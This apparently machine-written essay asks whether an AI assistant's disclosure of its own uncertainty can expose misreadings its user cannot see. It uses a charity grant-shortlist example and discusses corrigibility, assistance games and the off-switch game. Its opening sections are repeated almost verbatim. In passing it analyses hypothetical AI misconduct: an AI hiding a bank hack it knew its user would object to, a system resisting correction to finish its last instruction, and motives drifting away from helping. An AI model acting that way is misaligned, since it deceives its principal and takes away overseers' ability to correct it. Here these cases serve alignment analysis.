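# Can an AI assistant's disclosure of its own uncertainty expose the errors its user cannot see?

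## What is the detection gap, and what would disclosure have to do to close it?

An AI assistant is a program, now usually a large language model with access to some tools, that carries out tasks people describe in ordinary language. These descriptions are nearly always incomplete. Someone who asks for a summary, a flight or a shortlist leaves out much of what would make the result good, so the assistant has to infer the rest, and some of its inferences will be wrong. People catch many of these mistakes when they see the result, but they miss others. One proposed remedy for the mistakes they miss is for the assistant to tell people where it is unsure what they want.

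An assistant's *principal* is the person or body it acts for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic's Claude models should behave, uses the word for anyone Claude acts for and whose instructions it should heed. It lists three kinds: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. The problem can arise even when an assistant has only one principal.

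An assistant is *intent-aligned* if it is trying to do what its principal wants. The idea comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who called such a system "aligned" in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) and used the more specific term in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. The definition concerns only the assistant's motive, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes to the shop to buy apples because it thinks its employer likes them, when the employer actually prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned by this definition because it is trying to get what the employer wants.

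OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guide to how its models should behave, instead lists misunderstanding the task under "misaligned goals". Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible too. Under either definition, the mistake needs its own name. A *value-inference error* is a wrong conclusion by the assistant about what its principal wants.

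### Twenty applications out of 400

Suppose the director of a small charity has one free afternoon to go through 400 grant applications and asks an assistant to pick the 20 most promising. The assistant takes "promising" to mean a strong record, so it looks for applicants who have finished earlier projects, kept clean accounts and can show results. The director meant applicants who have no other way to fund their work and couldn't do it without this grant.

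The assistant carefully applies its criterion to all 400 and returns 20 names with a paragraph on each. The 20 look good, and by that criterion they are. The director reads the 20 paragraphs and starts on the award letters, and nobody checks the other 380.

The request was *underspecified*, meaning it left open something the assistant needed to know. This is common and isn't necessarily careless. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, focuses on requirements that users expect an agent to meet but never state. Askell and colleagues go further with "background desiderata", standards a user might fail to mention even when asked to spell out their final goals, such as a programmer's wish that the assistant stay in the programming language they are already using. A director who has spent ten years funding people whom nobody else will fund may not think of that as a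 criterion, because it is just what the charity does.

A bad inference is usually corrected when the principal looks at the result, sees that something is wrong and complains, and the assistant tries again. This works only if the principal can see the error. With the apples, the employer sees it on opening the bag. If the assistant had returned 12 names, or 20 names with a dog-grooming franchise among them, the director would have written back within a minute. But nothing about 20 strong applications shows that need played no part in choosing them. The evidence for that is in the other 380, which the director asked the assistant to screen so as not to have to read them.

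The problem can get worse with repetition. If the assistant keeps a memory of past work, the director's thanks look like confirmation that ranking by record was right, and next year the assistant may do it again with more confidence.

The *detection gap* is the set of value-inference errors that a principal would not notice unaided. Its size depends on the principal as well as the assistant. A deputy who knows the regular applicants by name might look at the same 20 and notice that someone is missing.

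Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, separates the existence of a mistake from its discovery in much the same way. Write M for the meaning a speaker intended, M̂ for the meaning the listener reconstructed, and d for the distance between them. A misunderstanding exists when

d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

where the threshold τ is the point at which the difference would change what the listener does, commits to or concludes. Whether anybody notices is no part of this definition. Noticing comes afterwards and sorts misunderstandings into three states: undetected, detected but unresolved, and detected and resolved. A correction can only move a case out of the first state if the interaction produces some evidence of the divergence and one of the parties can see it.

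Abbaschian also points out that a large divergence can be easier to recover from than a small one, because it tends to produce inconsistencies, while a small but consequential divergence can leave the exchange looking normal. In the grant example, the whole divergence is one adjective read in a reasonable sense, and it could redirect most of the money.

### Why this is neither lying nor getting the facts wrong

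The assistant in the example has not lied. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, follows the standard definition of lying, which is making a statement you believe to be false with the intention that the listener accept it as true. A model can therefore be inaccurate and still honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence, where incompetence means stating something false that the system assesses to be true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who passes on a linesman's mistaken offside call and is honest without being truthful.

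The grant assistant is close to that referee, except that the referee reported something false about the match, while the assistant may have reported nothing false about any applicant. The projects did finish, the accounts are clean, and a fact-checker would find no errors in the 20 paragraphs. If the director asked whether these were the 20 most promising applicants, the assistant would sincerely answer yes and be wrong, but its mistake would be about what the question meant.

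Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, have names for the two cases. In a "confidence trap" the assistant presents incorrect information with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. In a "silent mismatch" it serves a goal other than the one the user had, plausibly enough that neither side remarks on the difference. The grant shortlist is a silent mismatch. (Their term "invisible" covers any failure to which the user gives no overt reaction, which is a looser test than the one for the detection gap, since people also notice a bad answer and just leave.)

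So neither a ban on lying nor better fact-checking helps the director. An honest assistant might still be able to help by reporting its own uncertainty, since it may well detect that it is unsure what the director meant.

### What a flag looks like

A *flag* is any message in which the assistant says it is unsure what its principal wants. A value-inference error without a flag is a *silent error*. The three forms of flag differ mainly in when the assistant sends them.

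The earliest form of disclosure is a question before acting. Before it ranks anything, the assistant asks whether "promising" means likely to succeed or likely to go unfunded otherwise. OpenAI gives a fuller example, in which a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved account. The assistant first lists its plan, including an assumed preference for non-stop flights and a spending limit of $4,000, and asks for corrections. A question interrupts the user, and Christiano expects an aligned assistant to weigh that interruption against how much the decision matters and how confident it is in its guess. It can also misjudge when to interrupt, and so fail to ask about things it should have.

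A note on the work comes with the finished result. The assistant hands over its 20 names and explains in one line that it ranked applicants by past record and was not sure the director had meant that. The director does not have to wait and gets something concrete to react to, but now also has 20 attractive applications and a reason to be satisfied with them. Writing only "ranked by past record" would not count as a flag, because it gives the method without expressing doubt, though an alert director might still catch the error from it.

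The last form of disclosure is a later report. Perhaps the doubt only arises in the autumn, when the assistant helps with the charity's annual review and reads a sentence about why the founders set it up. It then tells the director that it may have used the wrong criterion in the spring. The spring money is gone by then, but the director can still use the report to correct next year's round.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* offers a similar division for a single response.

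## What is the detection gap, and what would disclosure have to do to close it?

An AI assistant is a program, now usually a large language model with access to some tools, that carries out tasks people describe in ordinary language. These descriptions are nearly always incomplete. Someone who asks for a summary, a flight or a shortlist leaves out much of what would make the result good, so the assistant has to infer the rest, and some of its inferences will be wrong. People catch many of these mistakes when they see the result, but they miss others. One proposed remedy for the ones they miss is for the assistant to tell people where it is unsure what they want.

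An assistant's *principal* is the person or body it acts for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. It lists three kinds: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. The problem can arise with only one principal.

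An assistant is *intent-aligned* if it is trying to do what its principal wants. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called such a system simply "aligned" in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) and used the more specific term in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. The definition concerns the assistant's motive, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them, when the employer actually prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned under this definition because it is trying to get what the employer wants.

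OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guide to how its models should behave, instead lists misunderstanding the task under "misaligned goals", with the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Christiano allows that a broader definition would be defensible too. A *value-inference error* is a wrong conclusion by the assistant about what its principal wants, whether or not the mistake counts as misalignment.

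### Twenty applications out of 400

Suppose the director of a small charity has 400 grant applications and one free afternoon. The director asks an assistant to pick the 20 most promising. The assistant takes "promising" to mean a strong record, so it looks for applicants who have finished earlier projects, kept clean accounts and shown results. The director meant applicants with no other route to funding, whose work depends on this grant.

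The assistant carefully applies its criterion to all 400 and returns 20 names with a paragraph on each. The selections look good, and by that criterion they are. The director reads the assistant's 20 paragraphs and starts on the award letters, and nobody reads the 380 it left out.

The request was *underspecified*, meaning it left open something the assistant needed to know. This is common and not necessarily careless. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, concerns requirements like this, which users expect an agent to meet but never state. Askell and colleagues go further with "background desiderata", which are standards a user might not mention even when spelling out their final goals, such as a programmer's wish that the assistant stay in the programming language they are already using. A director who has spent ten years funding people whom nobody else will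 fund may think of that as just what the charity does rather than as a criterion.

A principal usually corrects a bad inference by looking at the result, noticing that something is off and asking the assistant to try again. This works only if the principal can notice the error. With the apples, the employer can do so by opening the bag. If the assistant had returned 12 names, or 20 that included a dog-grooming franchise, the director would have written back within a minute. But the director can't tell from 20 strong applications that the assistant ignored need when choosing them. The evidence for that is in the other 380, which the director used the assistant to avoid reading.

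The problem can get worse with repetition. If the assistant remembers past work, the director's thanks look like confirmation, and next year it may rank by record again with more confidence.

The *detection gap* is the set of value-inference errors that a principal would not notice unaided. Its size depends on the principal as well as the assistant. A deputy who knows the regular applicants by name might look at the same 20 and wonder why someone was missing.

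Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, separates the existence of a mistake from its discovery in much the same way. Write M for the meaning a speaker intended, M̂ for the meaning the listener reconstructed, and d for the distance between them. A misunderstanding exists when

d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

where the threshold τ is the point at which the difference would change what the listener does, commits to or concludes. Whether anybody notices is no part of this definition. Noticing comes afterwards, and sorts misunderstandings into three states: undetected, detected but unresolved, and detected and resolved. A case can only leave the first state if the interaction produces some evidence of the divergence and one of the parties can see it.

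Abbaschian also argues that a large divergence can be easier to recover from than a small one, because it tends to produce inconsistencies, while a small but consequential one can leave the exchange looking normal. In the grant example, the whole divergence is in how one adjective is read. The reading is reasonable, but it could redirect most of the money.

### Why this is neither lying nor getting the facts wrong

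The assistant in the example has not lied. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, uses an established definition of lying, which requires the speaker to believe a statement is false and intend the listener to accept it as true. A model can therefore be inaccurate and still honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence, which it defines as stating something false that the system assesses to be true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example from football, in which a linesman wrongly judges a player offside and the referee, who passes on the call, is honest without being truthful.

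The grant assistant is much like that referee, except that the referee reported something false about the match, while the assistant may have reported nothing false about any applicant. The projects did finish and the accounts are clean, and a fact-checker who went through all 20 paragraphs would find nothing to correct. If the director asked whether these were the 20 most promising, the assistant would sincerely answer yes, but it would be wrong because it had misunderstood the question.

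Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, have names for the two cases. In a "confidence trap" the assistant presents incorrect information with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. In a "silent mismatch" it serves a goal other than the one the user had, plausibly enough that neither side remarks on the difference. The grant shortlist is a silent mismatch. (Their term "invisible" covers any failure to which the user gives no overt reaction, which is a looser test than the one for the detection gap, since people also notice a bad answer and just leave.)

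So neither a ban on lying nor better fact-checking helps the director. But an honest assistant might still be able to report that it doesn't know what the director meant, because it may well recognize its own uncertainty.

### What a flag looks like

A *flag* is any message in which the assistant says it is unsure what its principal wants. A *silent error* is a value-inference error without a flag. Flags come in three forms, which differ mainly in when they arrive.

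The earliest disclosure is a question before acting. Before it ranks anything, the assistant asks whether "promising" means likely to succeed or unlikely to get funding elsewhere. OpenAI gives a fuller example, in which a user wants everything for a business trip to London booked through a saved account. The assistant first lists what it is about to do, including an assumed preference for non-stop flights and a spending limit of $4,000, and asks for corrections. Questions interrupt the user, and Christiano expects an aligned assistant to weigh the interruption against how much the decision matters and how confident it is in its guess. But an assistant can misjudge when to interrupt, and then it won't ask some questions it should have asked.

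A note on the work comes with the finished result. The assistant hands over its 20 names with a line explaining that it ranked applicants by past record and was not sure the director had meant that. The director does not have to wait and gets something concrete to react to, but the 20 applications are attractive, which gives the director a reason to be satisfied with them. "Ranked by past record" alone would not count as a flag, because it gives the method without expressing doubt, though an alert director might still catch the error from it.

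The last form is a report made after the work is done. Perhaps the doubt only arises in the autumn, when the assistant is helping with the charity's annual review and finds a sentence about why the founders set the charity up. It then tells the director that it may have used the wrong criterion in the spring. The spring money is gone by then, but the director can still use the report to avoid the same mistake in next year's round.

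*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies AI agents that research a question and write up the answer, and it sorts their responses to underspecified requests in a similar way. An agent may ask for clarification. It may recognise that something is missing, state an assumption and carry on, which amounts to a note on the work. Or it may answer with no sign that it noticed the omission, and if it also guessed wrong, the result is a silent error.

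### Four things that have to happen

For a flag to take an error out of the detection gap, four things have to happen, in this order:

1. The assistant doubts the inference it got wrong. "Doubt" is a loose word for a program, and means only that the assistant gives real weight to another reading of the request. It has to be the right doubt. An assistant that hesitates over whether to admit two late applications, and never over "promising", fails here.
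2. The assistant reports the doubt.
3. The principal reads the report, and reads it closely enough to see what it is about.
4. The principal answers correctly, while there is still time to change the outcome.

The assistant's side of this may look like the easy half, since Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that even a rough picture of people's preferences is enough to predict that they don't want to be misled. The principal can also go wrong. A director who is asked "is past record a reasonable basis for ranking?" may well say yes, because it is reasonable, and so confirm the mistake. The assistant has some control over how much time there is. OpenAI wants an assistant that is unsure of the user's goals to limit the irreversible harm from a misunderstanding, and in one of its examples the assistant offers to archive old promotional emails that the user asked it to delete. The equivalent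 for the charity would be to hold back the 380 rejection letters for a week.

Each condition has a rate, and the share of the detection gap that disclosure closes is the product of the four:

share closed = P(doubt) × P(report | doubt) × P(read | report) × P(right answer in time | read)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second rate is the share of doubts that the assistant reports, the third is the share of those reports that the principal reads, and the fourth is the share of the reports read that get a good answer in time. Suppose there are 100 errors that the director would never have noticed, and every rate is 80%. The assistant doubts 80 of them and reports 64 of those doubts. The director reads about 51 of the reports and gives about 41 good answers in time. The other 59 errors remain, even though each rate would look respectable on its own.

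The share of the gap that disclosure closes is the product of four rates, so it can't exceed the smallest of them. If the assistant doubts only a fifth of its hidden errors, disclosure can close at most a fifth of the gap, even if the assistant reports every doubt and the director attends to every report. Closing 80% of the gap with four equal rates would require each to be about 95%.

The first rate has to cover errors inside the gap, because a figure for all of the assistant's errors can be badly misleading. An assistant might doubt nine in ten of its value-inference errors overall but only three in ten of the hidden ones, because the errors it doubts are mostly messy ones that the director would have spotted anyway. If the other three rates are each 80%, using the overall figure would make it seem that disclosure closes 46% of the gap, when it actually closes 15%. The later rates also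 have to be specific to errors inside the gap. The director may read most of what the assistant sends but skip a query about the word "promising" because it looks like a quibble, so the product should use the reading rate for that kind of query.

*Recall* is the share of value-inference errors that the assistant flags. *Precision* is the share of flags that point to a real error or a real gap in the instructions. Suppose that over a year the assistant makes ten value-inference errors for the charity and sends 30 flags. Six flags each point to a different error. Another nine point to something the director had left open, although the assistant guessed right. The remaining 15 point to neither an error nor a gap. Recall is six out of ten, or 60%, and precision is six plus nine out of 30, or 50%.

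Within the gap, recall is the product of the first two rates, so 80% and 80% give a recall of 64%. An assistant could raise recall to 100% by flagging everything, including each of the 400 applications and the meaning of "promising". Precision would then fall sharply, and the third rate would probably fall too, since people who receive many flags may stop reading them. The director can work out precision by checking the flags that arrive. To work out recall, the director would also have to count the errors the assistant didn't flag, and the evidence for those is in the pile of 380.

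## Why expect an honest assistant to close the gap?

The optimistic case is that an assistant would need to know little to close the gap. Paul Christiano makes this case in *Corrigibility*, an essay that alignment researchers were still debating in 2026. He calls an AI system *corrigible* if it helps people keep control of it, find out whether they built the right thing, correct it if they didn't, avoid unpleasant surprises and clarify what they want. Others had often used the word much more narrowly, for behaviors such as obeying an off switch. The charity director needs an assistant close to the one Christiano describes.

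Laid out as premises and applied to an assistant like the director's, the argument goes:

1. An assistant with only a rough idea of what people want can still predict that they want to know what it is doing and don't want it to mislead them.
2. An intent-aligned assistant acts on this prediction, because staying informed is one of the things its principal wants.
3. The assistant can also predict that its principal would want its rough idea to get better, so it looks for correction.
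4. Prediction improves with capability, so a smarter assistant should do all this more reliably.

If all four hold, the assistant should volunteer where it may have misread the director, which would expose errors the director could never have spotted.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Nobody needs a detailed theory of human values to guess that a person who presses an off button wants the machine to turn off. The second premise depends on the kind of assistant. Christiano describes one that acts on people's short-term preferences, including their preferences about the assistant itself. It needs no special mechanism to make it turn off, because it does so when the person at the button wants it to. He contrasts it with a system that pursues its own picture of someone's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. If that picture is slightly off, the system starts to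 treat correction as an obstacle, and it and the person become adversaries. He expects the same trouble when the system's model is misspecified, that is, when the truth about the person isn't among the hypotheses it considers.

The third premise extends the argument to an agent's successors. An agent that builds or trains a successor would normally pass on its own preferences, including any distortions. A corrigible agent instead wants the successor to have the overseer's preferences, even though its own copy of them is imperfect. Christiano calls the result a "basin of attraction", a region of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. Developers then only have to build an agent that starts somewhere in that region, rather than one with exactly the right preferences.

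On the fourth, he expects that there will be plenty of evidence on whether systems can predict these things long before the systems are powerful enough for it to matter. But he limits this claim mostly to situations like those the system trained on. To make systems reliable elsewhere, he looks to adversarial training, in which people search for cases where the system fails and train it on those. He grants that learned corrigibility can't by itself protect against such failures.

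Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced corrigibility to AI, suggested that these predictions only look easy to humans. Christiano answers that, given a description of a plan, judging whether it would mislead someone is objectively easier than devising a strategic deception. A system that can devise such a deception should therefore be able to judge whether a plan is misleading.

### Making disclosure the job

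Christiano expects openness to follow from a general wish to do what people want, while others would build it in as a duty. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose AI models whose one overriding objective is to help a designated principal understand, guide and correct them. Harms had developed the idea the year before. Two of the traits they list bear directly on the detection gap. "Active transparency" means the model volunteers its reasoning, its uncertainties and its possible flaws in a form the principal can follow. "Guidance-seeking" means it asks for advice before irreversible or ambiguous decisions, so that errors don't build up until no one can fix them.

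Their example is a principal who asks the model to "maximize company profits". The model asks about the timeframe, limits on its methods, and whether it should flag possible harm to outsiders. It also assures the principal that they can change or halt the objective at any time. These are sensible questions, but the case is easy because almost anyone would see that "maximize profits" leaves a lot open. Far fewer people would think to question the word "promising".

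Their smaller example, meant as training material, is more useful. An agent finds a refrigerator door open and closes it, because closing a door is easy to undo and spoiled food can't be restored. It then tells the principal, in case there was a time-sensitive reason to leave the door open. The agent speaks up because of the kind of situation it is in, without any particular evidence that it made a mistake. A rule like that could catch errors the agent had no specific reason to suspect. For the charity, the irreversible step of rejecting 380 applicants would be an obvious trigger, but the assistant would still have to choose what to ask. If it asks "Shall I send the 380 rejections?", the director, who likes the shortlist, says yes.

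Potham and Harms present all this as a research agenda. They propose training models of various sizes and testing, among other things, how the models communicate uncertainty and handle ambiguous instructions. The paper describes the behavior they want but reports no experiment that produced it.

Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, proposes an approach he calls "do what I mean and check". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do most of the mental work people can.) Herd wants the system's central goal to be following its principal's instructions as the principal meant them, and he compares it to a good employee. This employee, when first asked to prepare some reports, says which reports they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish. If the boss asks them to set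 up a European division, they present possible plans before committing to one, even if they are sure their own would work. They also don't act on their own conclusions about what the boss deep down wants, for example by clearing the boss's calendar for a month so the boss can take a vacation.

The employee in the first of these cases isn't in doubt but routinely repeats the task back, so the boss can object whether or not the employee suspects anything is wrong. This avoids much of the problem. If the grant assistant had written "I'll rank all 400 by past record and send you the top 20", the director might well have stopped it there, because the message would have revealed the wrong inference even without flagging any uncertainty.

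The assistant has to state the right inference, though. "I'll pick the 20 most promising and write a paragraph on each" also repeats the task back, and the director would approve it without learning anything. A job like this involves dozens of small interpretations, too many to read out, so the assistant has to pick the ones that somebody might dispute. Herd's ideal employee gets this right because the employee has "an accurate estimate of the uncertainty in what was meant". That is a lot to assume about a program, and such an estimate is most of what the director is missing.

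Herd also proposes that the principal ask the system how it would interpret various commands and how its alignment could go wrong. This helps a principal who is already worried. A director who asked "what did you take 'promising' to mean?" would find the error in seconds, but someone who thinks to ask that has already half noticed it. Routinely asking "what did you assume?" would work better because it requires no suspicion about any particular word, though it still depends on which assumptions the assistant lists.

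A year later, Herd (2025) was more cautious in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*. He writes that having a system predict the outcome of a major request before carrying it out would not be foolproof, and would help in proportion to how well the system predicts. He also argues that a system that cares most about completing its last instruction has a reason to avoid correction, since a new goal would stop it from finishing the old one. This counts against the third premise, that the assistant looks for correction, at least for a system with that goal. Herd suggests a standing order that puts accepting future commands ahead of the current task, though he admits that it feels like "a clumsy hack".

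Developers have put milder versions of the duty in writing. Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023) lists principles for choosing between a model's possible responses, including one that favors the response that asks the user for clarification if unsure. OpenAI's guide has a similar aim in its itemized plan for the London trip and its preference for steps that the assistant can undo. Askell and colleagues also say that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior might not always live up to their document, and they promise to report the discrepancies.

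Even an assistant that followed such norms perfectly would leave some errors hidden, because a rule like "if unsure, ask" applies only when the assistant is unsure. The grant assistant gave no weight to a second reading of "promising", so it could follow the rule and still send its 20 names without comment. An assistant is also more helpful when it fills in the standards that users never think to mention, but the more of these it fills in, the more inferences it makes that nobody sees.

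### Wanting to tell, and having something to tell

Christiano's four premises concern what the assistant wants and what it can predict about people in general. Applying them to the director's shortlist requires a fifth premise, that the assistant can tell which of its own inferences are doubtful.

Any assistant could predict that the director would object to a shortlist chosen by the wrong criterion. But to recognize that this shortlist was chosen by the wrong criterion, the assistant would have to know what the director meant by "promising", which is what it has misunderstood. If it checks its work by asking whether the director would be happy with these 20 names, it relies on the same misunderstanding and concludes that the director would be.

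Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky works for lies but doesn't carry over to this case. A system that plans to deceive someone has what it needs to judge whether the plan would mislead, because the deception is part of the plan. An assistant that has misread a word has no such plan to inspect. In terms of the four rates, wanting to disclose can raise the share of doubts that the assistant reports, perhaps to nearly all, but it doesn't directly raise the share of hidden errors that the assistant doubts in the first place.

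Wanting correction may help indirectly, by giving an assistant a reason to look for its own mistakes, which takes a program little time. It could write down five meanings of "promising", rank the 400 applications by each and compare the results. If the five lists of 20 had only three names in common, it would have good reason to ask what the director meant, even if it had felt no doubt beforehand. This is probably the best argument that an assistant that wants to tell its user about a mistake will do so. But the check works only if the assistant picks out "promising" from all the words in the request and one of its five meanings is close to what the director had in mind.

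Wei Dai raised an early version of this problem in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), which criticizes Christiano's scheme for building a capable system by splitting hard tasks into small pieces and having a limited overseer handle each one. Dai worried that the ability to understand a request would be lost in the splitting. When Dai tries to be helpful in the relevant sense, it seems to involve building a model of the user from everything available, using it to interpret the request, and then balancing the request against the user's values and the need to leave the user in control. People can't fully explain how they do any of this, so they can't break it into pieces for overseers to handle.

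Language is ambiguous, and Dai adds that the ambiguity is often "far from apparent to someone with a shallow understanding of the language". Such a reader misinterprets a sentence without realizing that it could be read another way. This challenges the fifth premise, that the assistant can tell which of its inferences are doubtful, even if the assistant has good intentions.

In the discussion under the post, Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make some money and hacks into a bank undetected, not knowing that its user would think this wrong. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, not of corrigibility. He said that errors of this kind can't be avoided in general, though he expected a competent system to avoid such an easy one. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the system had hidden the hack because it knew the user would object, or had cut back its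 usual ways of inviting feedback. A system has to go out of its way to do either of these, which makes them easier to prevent.

Dai objected that Christiano's own list of what a corrigible system does includes helping people clarify their preferences, which already seems to require near-human skill at modeling the user and detecting ambiguity. Christiano said he had meant a system that helps "to the best of their abilities", without implying any particular level of skill, and conceded that the essay had been unclear. He wasn't optimistic about starting with a system that was already good at detecting ambiguity, but he hoped the skill would grow along with its other skills.

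This reply preserves the argument about motive but makes it much less useful to the director, because an assistant that flags its misreadings as well as it can may still flag very few. The argument then depends entirely on the fourth premise, that more capable assistants predict better.

Developments since 2018 have supported Christiano on this point. Today's models learned language from enormous amounts of text, and their grasp of it isn't shallow. In 2024 Herd estimated that they understood what people mean over 90% of the time, and they have improved a great deal since. Dai's overly literal machine is no longer the usual problem. But the same improvement changes which errors are left. Suppose an older assistant misreads 100 requests in a year and has doubts about 50 of them, while a newer one misreads only 20 and has doubts about 5. The newer assistant leaves 15 unflagged errors where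 the older one left 50, so its users are much better off. Yet it flags a smaller share of its errors, 25% against 50%, because the ones that remain are mostly cases where a fluent reader sees one natural meaning and moves on. These figures are invented, and a real assistant might both make fewer errors and flag a larger share of them. The example shows only that better prediction can shrink the detection gap even if disclosure doesn't catch a larger share of errors.

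### Can the assistant flag a problem as it meets it?

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, doubts that corrections will keep leading to further corrections, as the basin image suggests. Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak that shows up there, but whether the ship survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear depends on how well they understood the differences between the lake and the ocean. The storm represents the situation after an AI system has helped to run a string of research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it acts as it does. Gillen expects developers to fix the visible flaws quickly and then have nothing to guide further fixes, while the flaws that matter remain.

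According to the basin argument, the AI helps here by reporting its own flaws. Gillen allows that introspection may reveal a few. But for most of the important changes, he thinks the AI is "in the same position as the AI researcher", guessing what will happen under conditions neither has encountered. An AI that only answers honestly when asked leaves even more of the search for flaws to humans. Gillen is therefore also challenging the fifth premise, and through it the promise of the third, because an assistant may sincerely seek correction without knowing what needs correcting.

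His subject is different from the director's problem. He is concerned with motives that look fine in testing and come apart later, as when a person keeps up a habit that pleased their parents until the day they examine it. The grant assistant's motives are fine throughout. But his point about the limits of repeated correction carries over, and a little arithmetic makes it plain. Say an assistant has H standing misreadings of its principal, which it repeats every year. It is capable of doubting a share s of them. Each year, flags and answers clear up a share r of the ones it can doubt and hasn't yet corrected. The number left after n years is

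H × [(1 − s) + s × (1 − r)ⁿ]

With 100 misreadings, s at 40% and r at 50%, 80 are left after one year, 70 after two and about 61 after five. The total never falls below 60 unless s rises. The early progress is real, but anyone watching the flags dwindle might conclude that the assistant now understood its principal.

Gillen reports some success in convincing both Harms and Herd of his argument. Herd wrote in a comment under the post that he now thought "there really isn't much of a basin", though he still expected an AI to help somewhat in guessing how it or its successor might go wrong. Gillen accepts that each problem caught improves the odds a little, but he thinks the gains run out fast.

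One commenter asked why an AI couldn't run into a problem, notice it and flag it. Gillen seemed to consider only two cases, an AI that can only speculate about future problems and an AI that the problems have already changed, so that it no longer wants to help. In the formula, the commenter's suggestion would let s rise as the work goes on.

Gillen agreed that a middle ground could exist, but most of the examples he could think of were closer to all or nothing. People usually realize all at once that they don't endorse a habit, and don't spend long following it while wondering about it. One gradual case he allowed was an AI that defers to its overseer only while it thinks the overseer knows more. That belief might weaken over time, and the AI might feel obliged to say so.

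The reply was that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and that people who lose their religion tend to do so in stages. They find they were wrong about one narrow point, then another, and begin to suspect they will change their minds. They could tell someone at any of these stages. Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy, in which the developers are like a pastor who tries to catch the process early and sometimes succeeds. But he had also seen a stage go differently, with a slow buildup that the person doesn't acknowledge, then a crisis and a quick change. He ended by saying that he was not claiming a strict dilemma, and that there are many routes from the first condition to the second, which are hard to catch "even from the inside".

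For an assistant that has misread a request, the commenter's middle ground looks wider than it does for Gillen's AI. Its motives aren't shifting, so it will still be inclined to report any problem it finds, and the evidence comes from outside, a little at a time. Application 212 might mention that every other funder has said no. The charity's old award letters, if the assistant has them, might repeatedly mention the same thing. If the assistant had stopped at application 212 to ask whether this mattered, it would have lost nothing, and the spring money would still be in the bank.

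Gillen's unacknowledged buildup could happen here too. An assistant that ranks applicants by past record can easily treat the news that every other funder said no as a reason to mark an applicant down. Application 213 may include the same news and lose marks too. By the end, the assistant has read dozens of hints about what the director wanted and counted each one as a reason to put the applicant in the pile of 380.

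## When does an uncertain assistant ask, and when is it silently wrong?

The assistant that marked applicants down because every other funder had refused them had plenty of evidence about what the director wanted, but it lacked a reading of "promising" that this evidence could support. AI research on *assistance games* precisely distinguishes lacking evidence from lacking such a reading.

In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a machine share a goal that only the human knows. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that achieves a given goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behavior. In the formal definition, from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), both players receive the same payoff, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,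 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the field's three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is the human's behavior.

For the grant assistant, θ is what the director means by "promising". The assistant gives each candidate meaning a starting probability. It then uses Bayes' rule to multiply the odds on each meaning by how well that meaning fits each new piece of evidence. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games of this kind in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their solutions, the human player began to teach, choosing actions partly to show the machine what mattered, but a director who doesn't suspect that the assistant has misread "promising" has no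 reason to do this.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study when a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

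If the human allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting gets the robot all the good outcomes and none of the bad ones. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is an average over the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U.

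Suppose a shortlist chosen on the right reading is worth 10 to the charity, and one chosen on the wrong reading is worth −20, because the money is gone and the people it was meant for have been turned down. If an assistant that is 90% sure of its reading sends the award letters itself, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it instead proposes the shortlist to a director who stops every bad one, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The difference, Δ, is 2, so the assistant should wait for the director.

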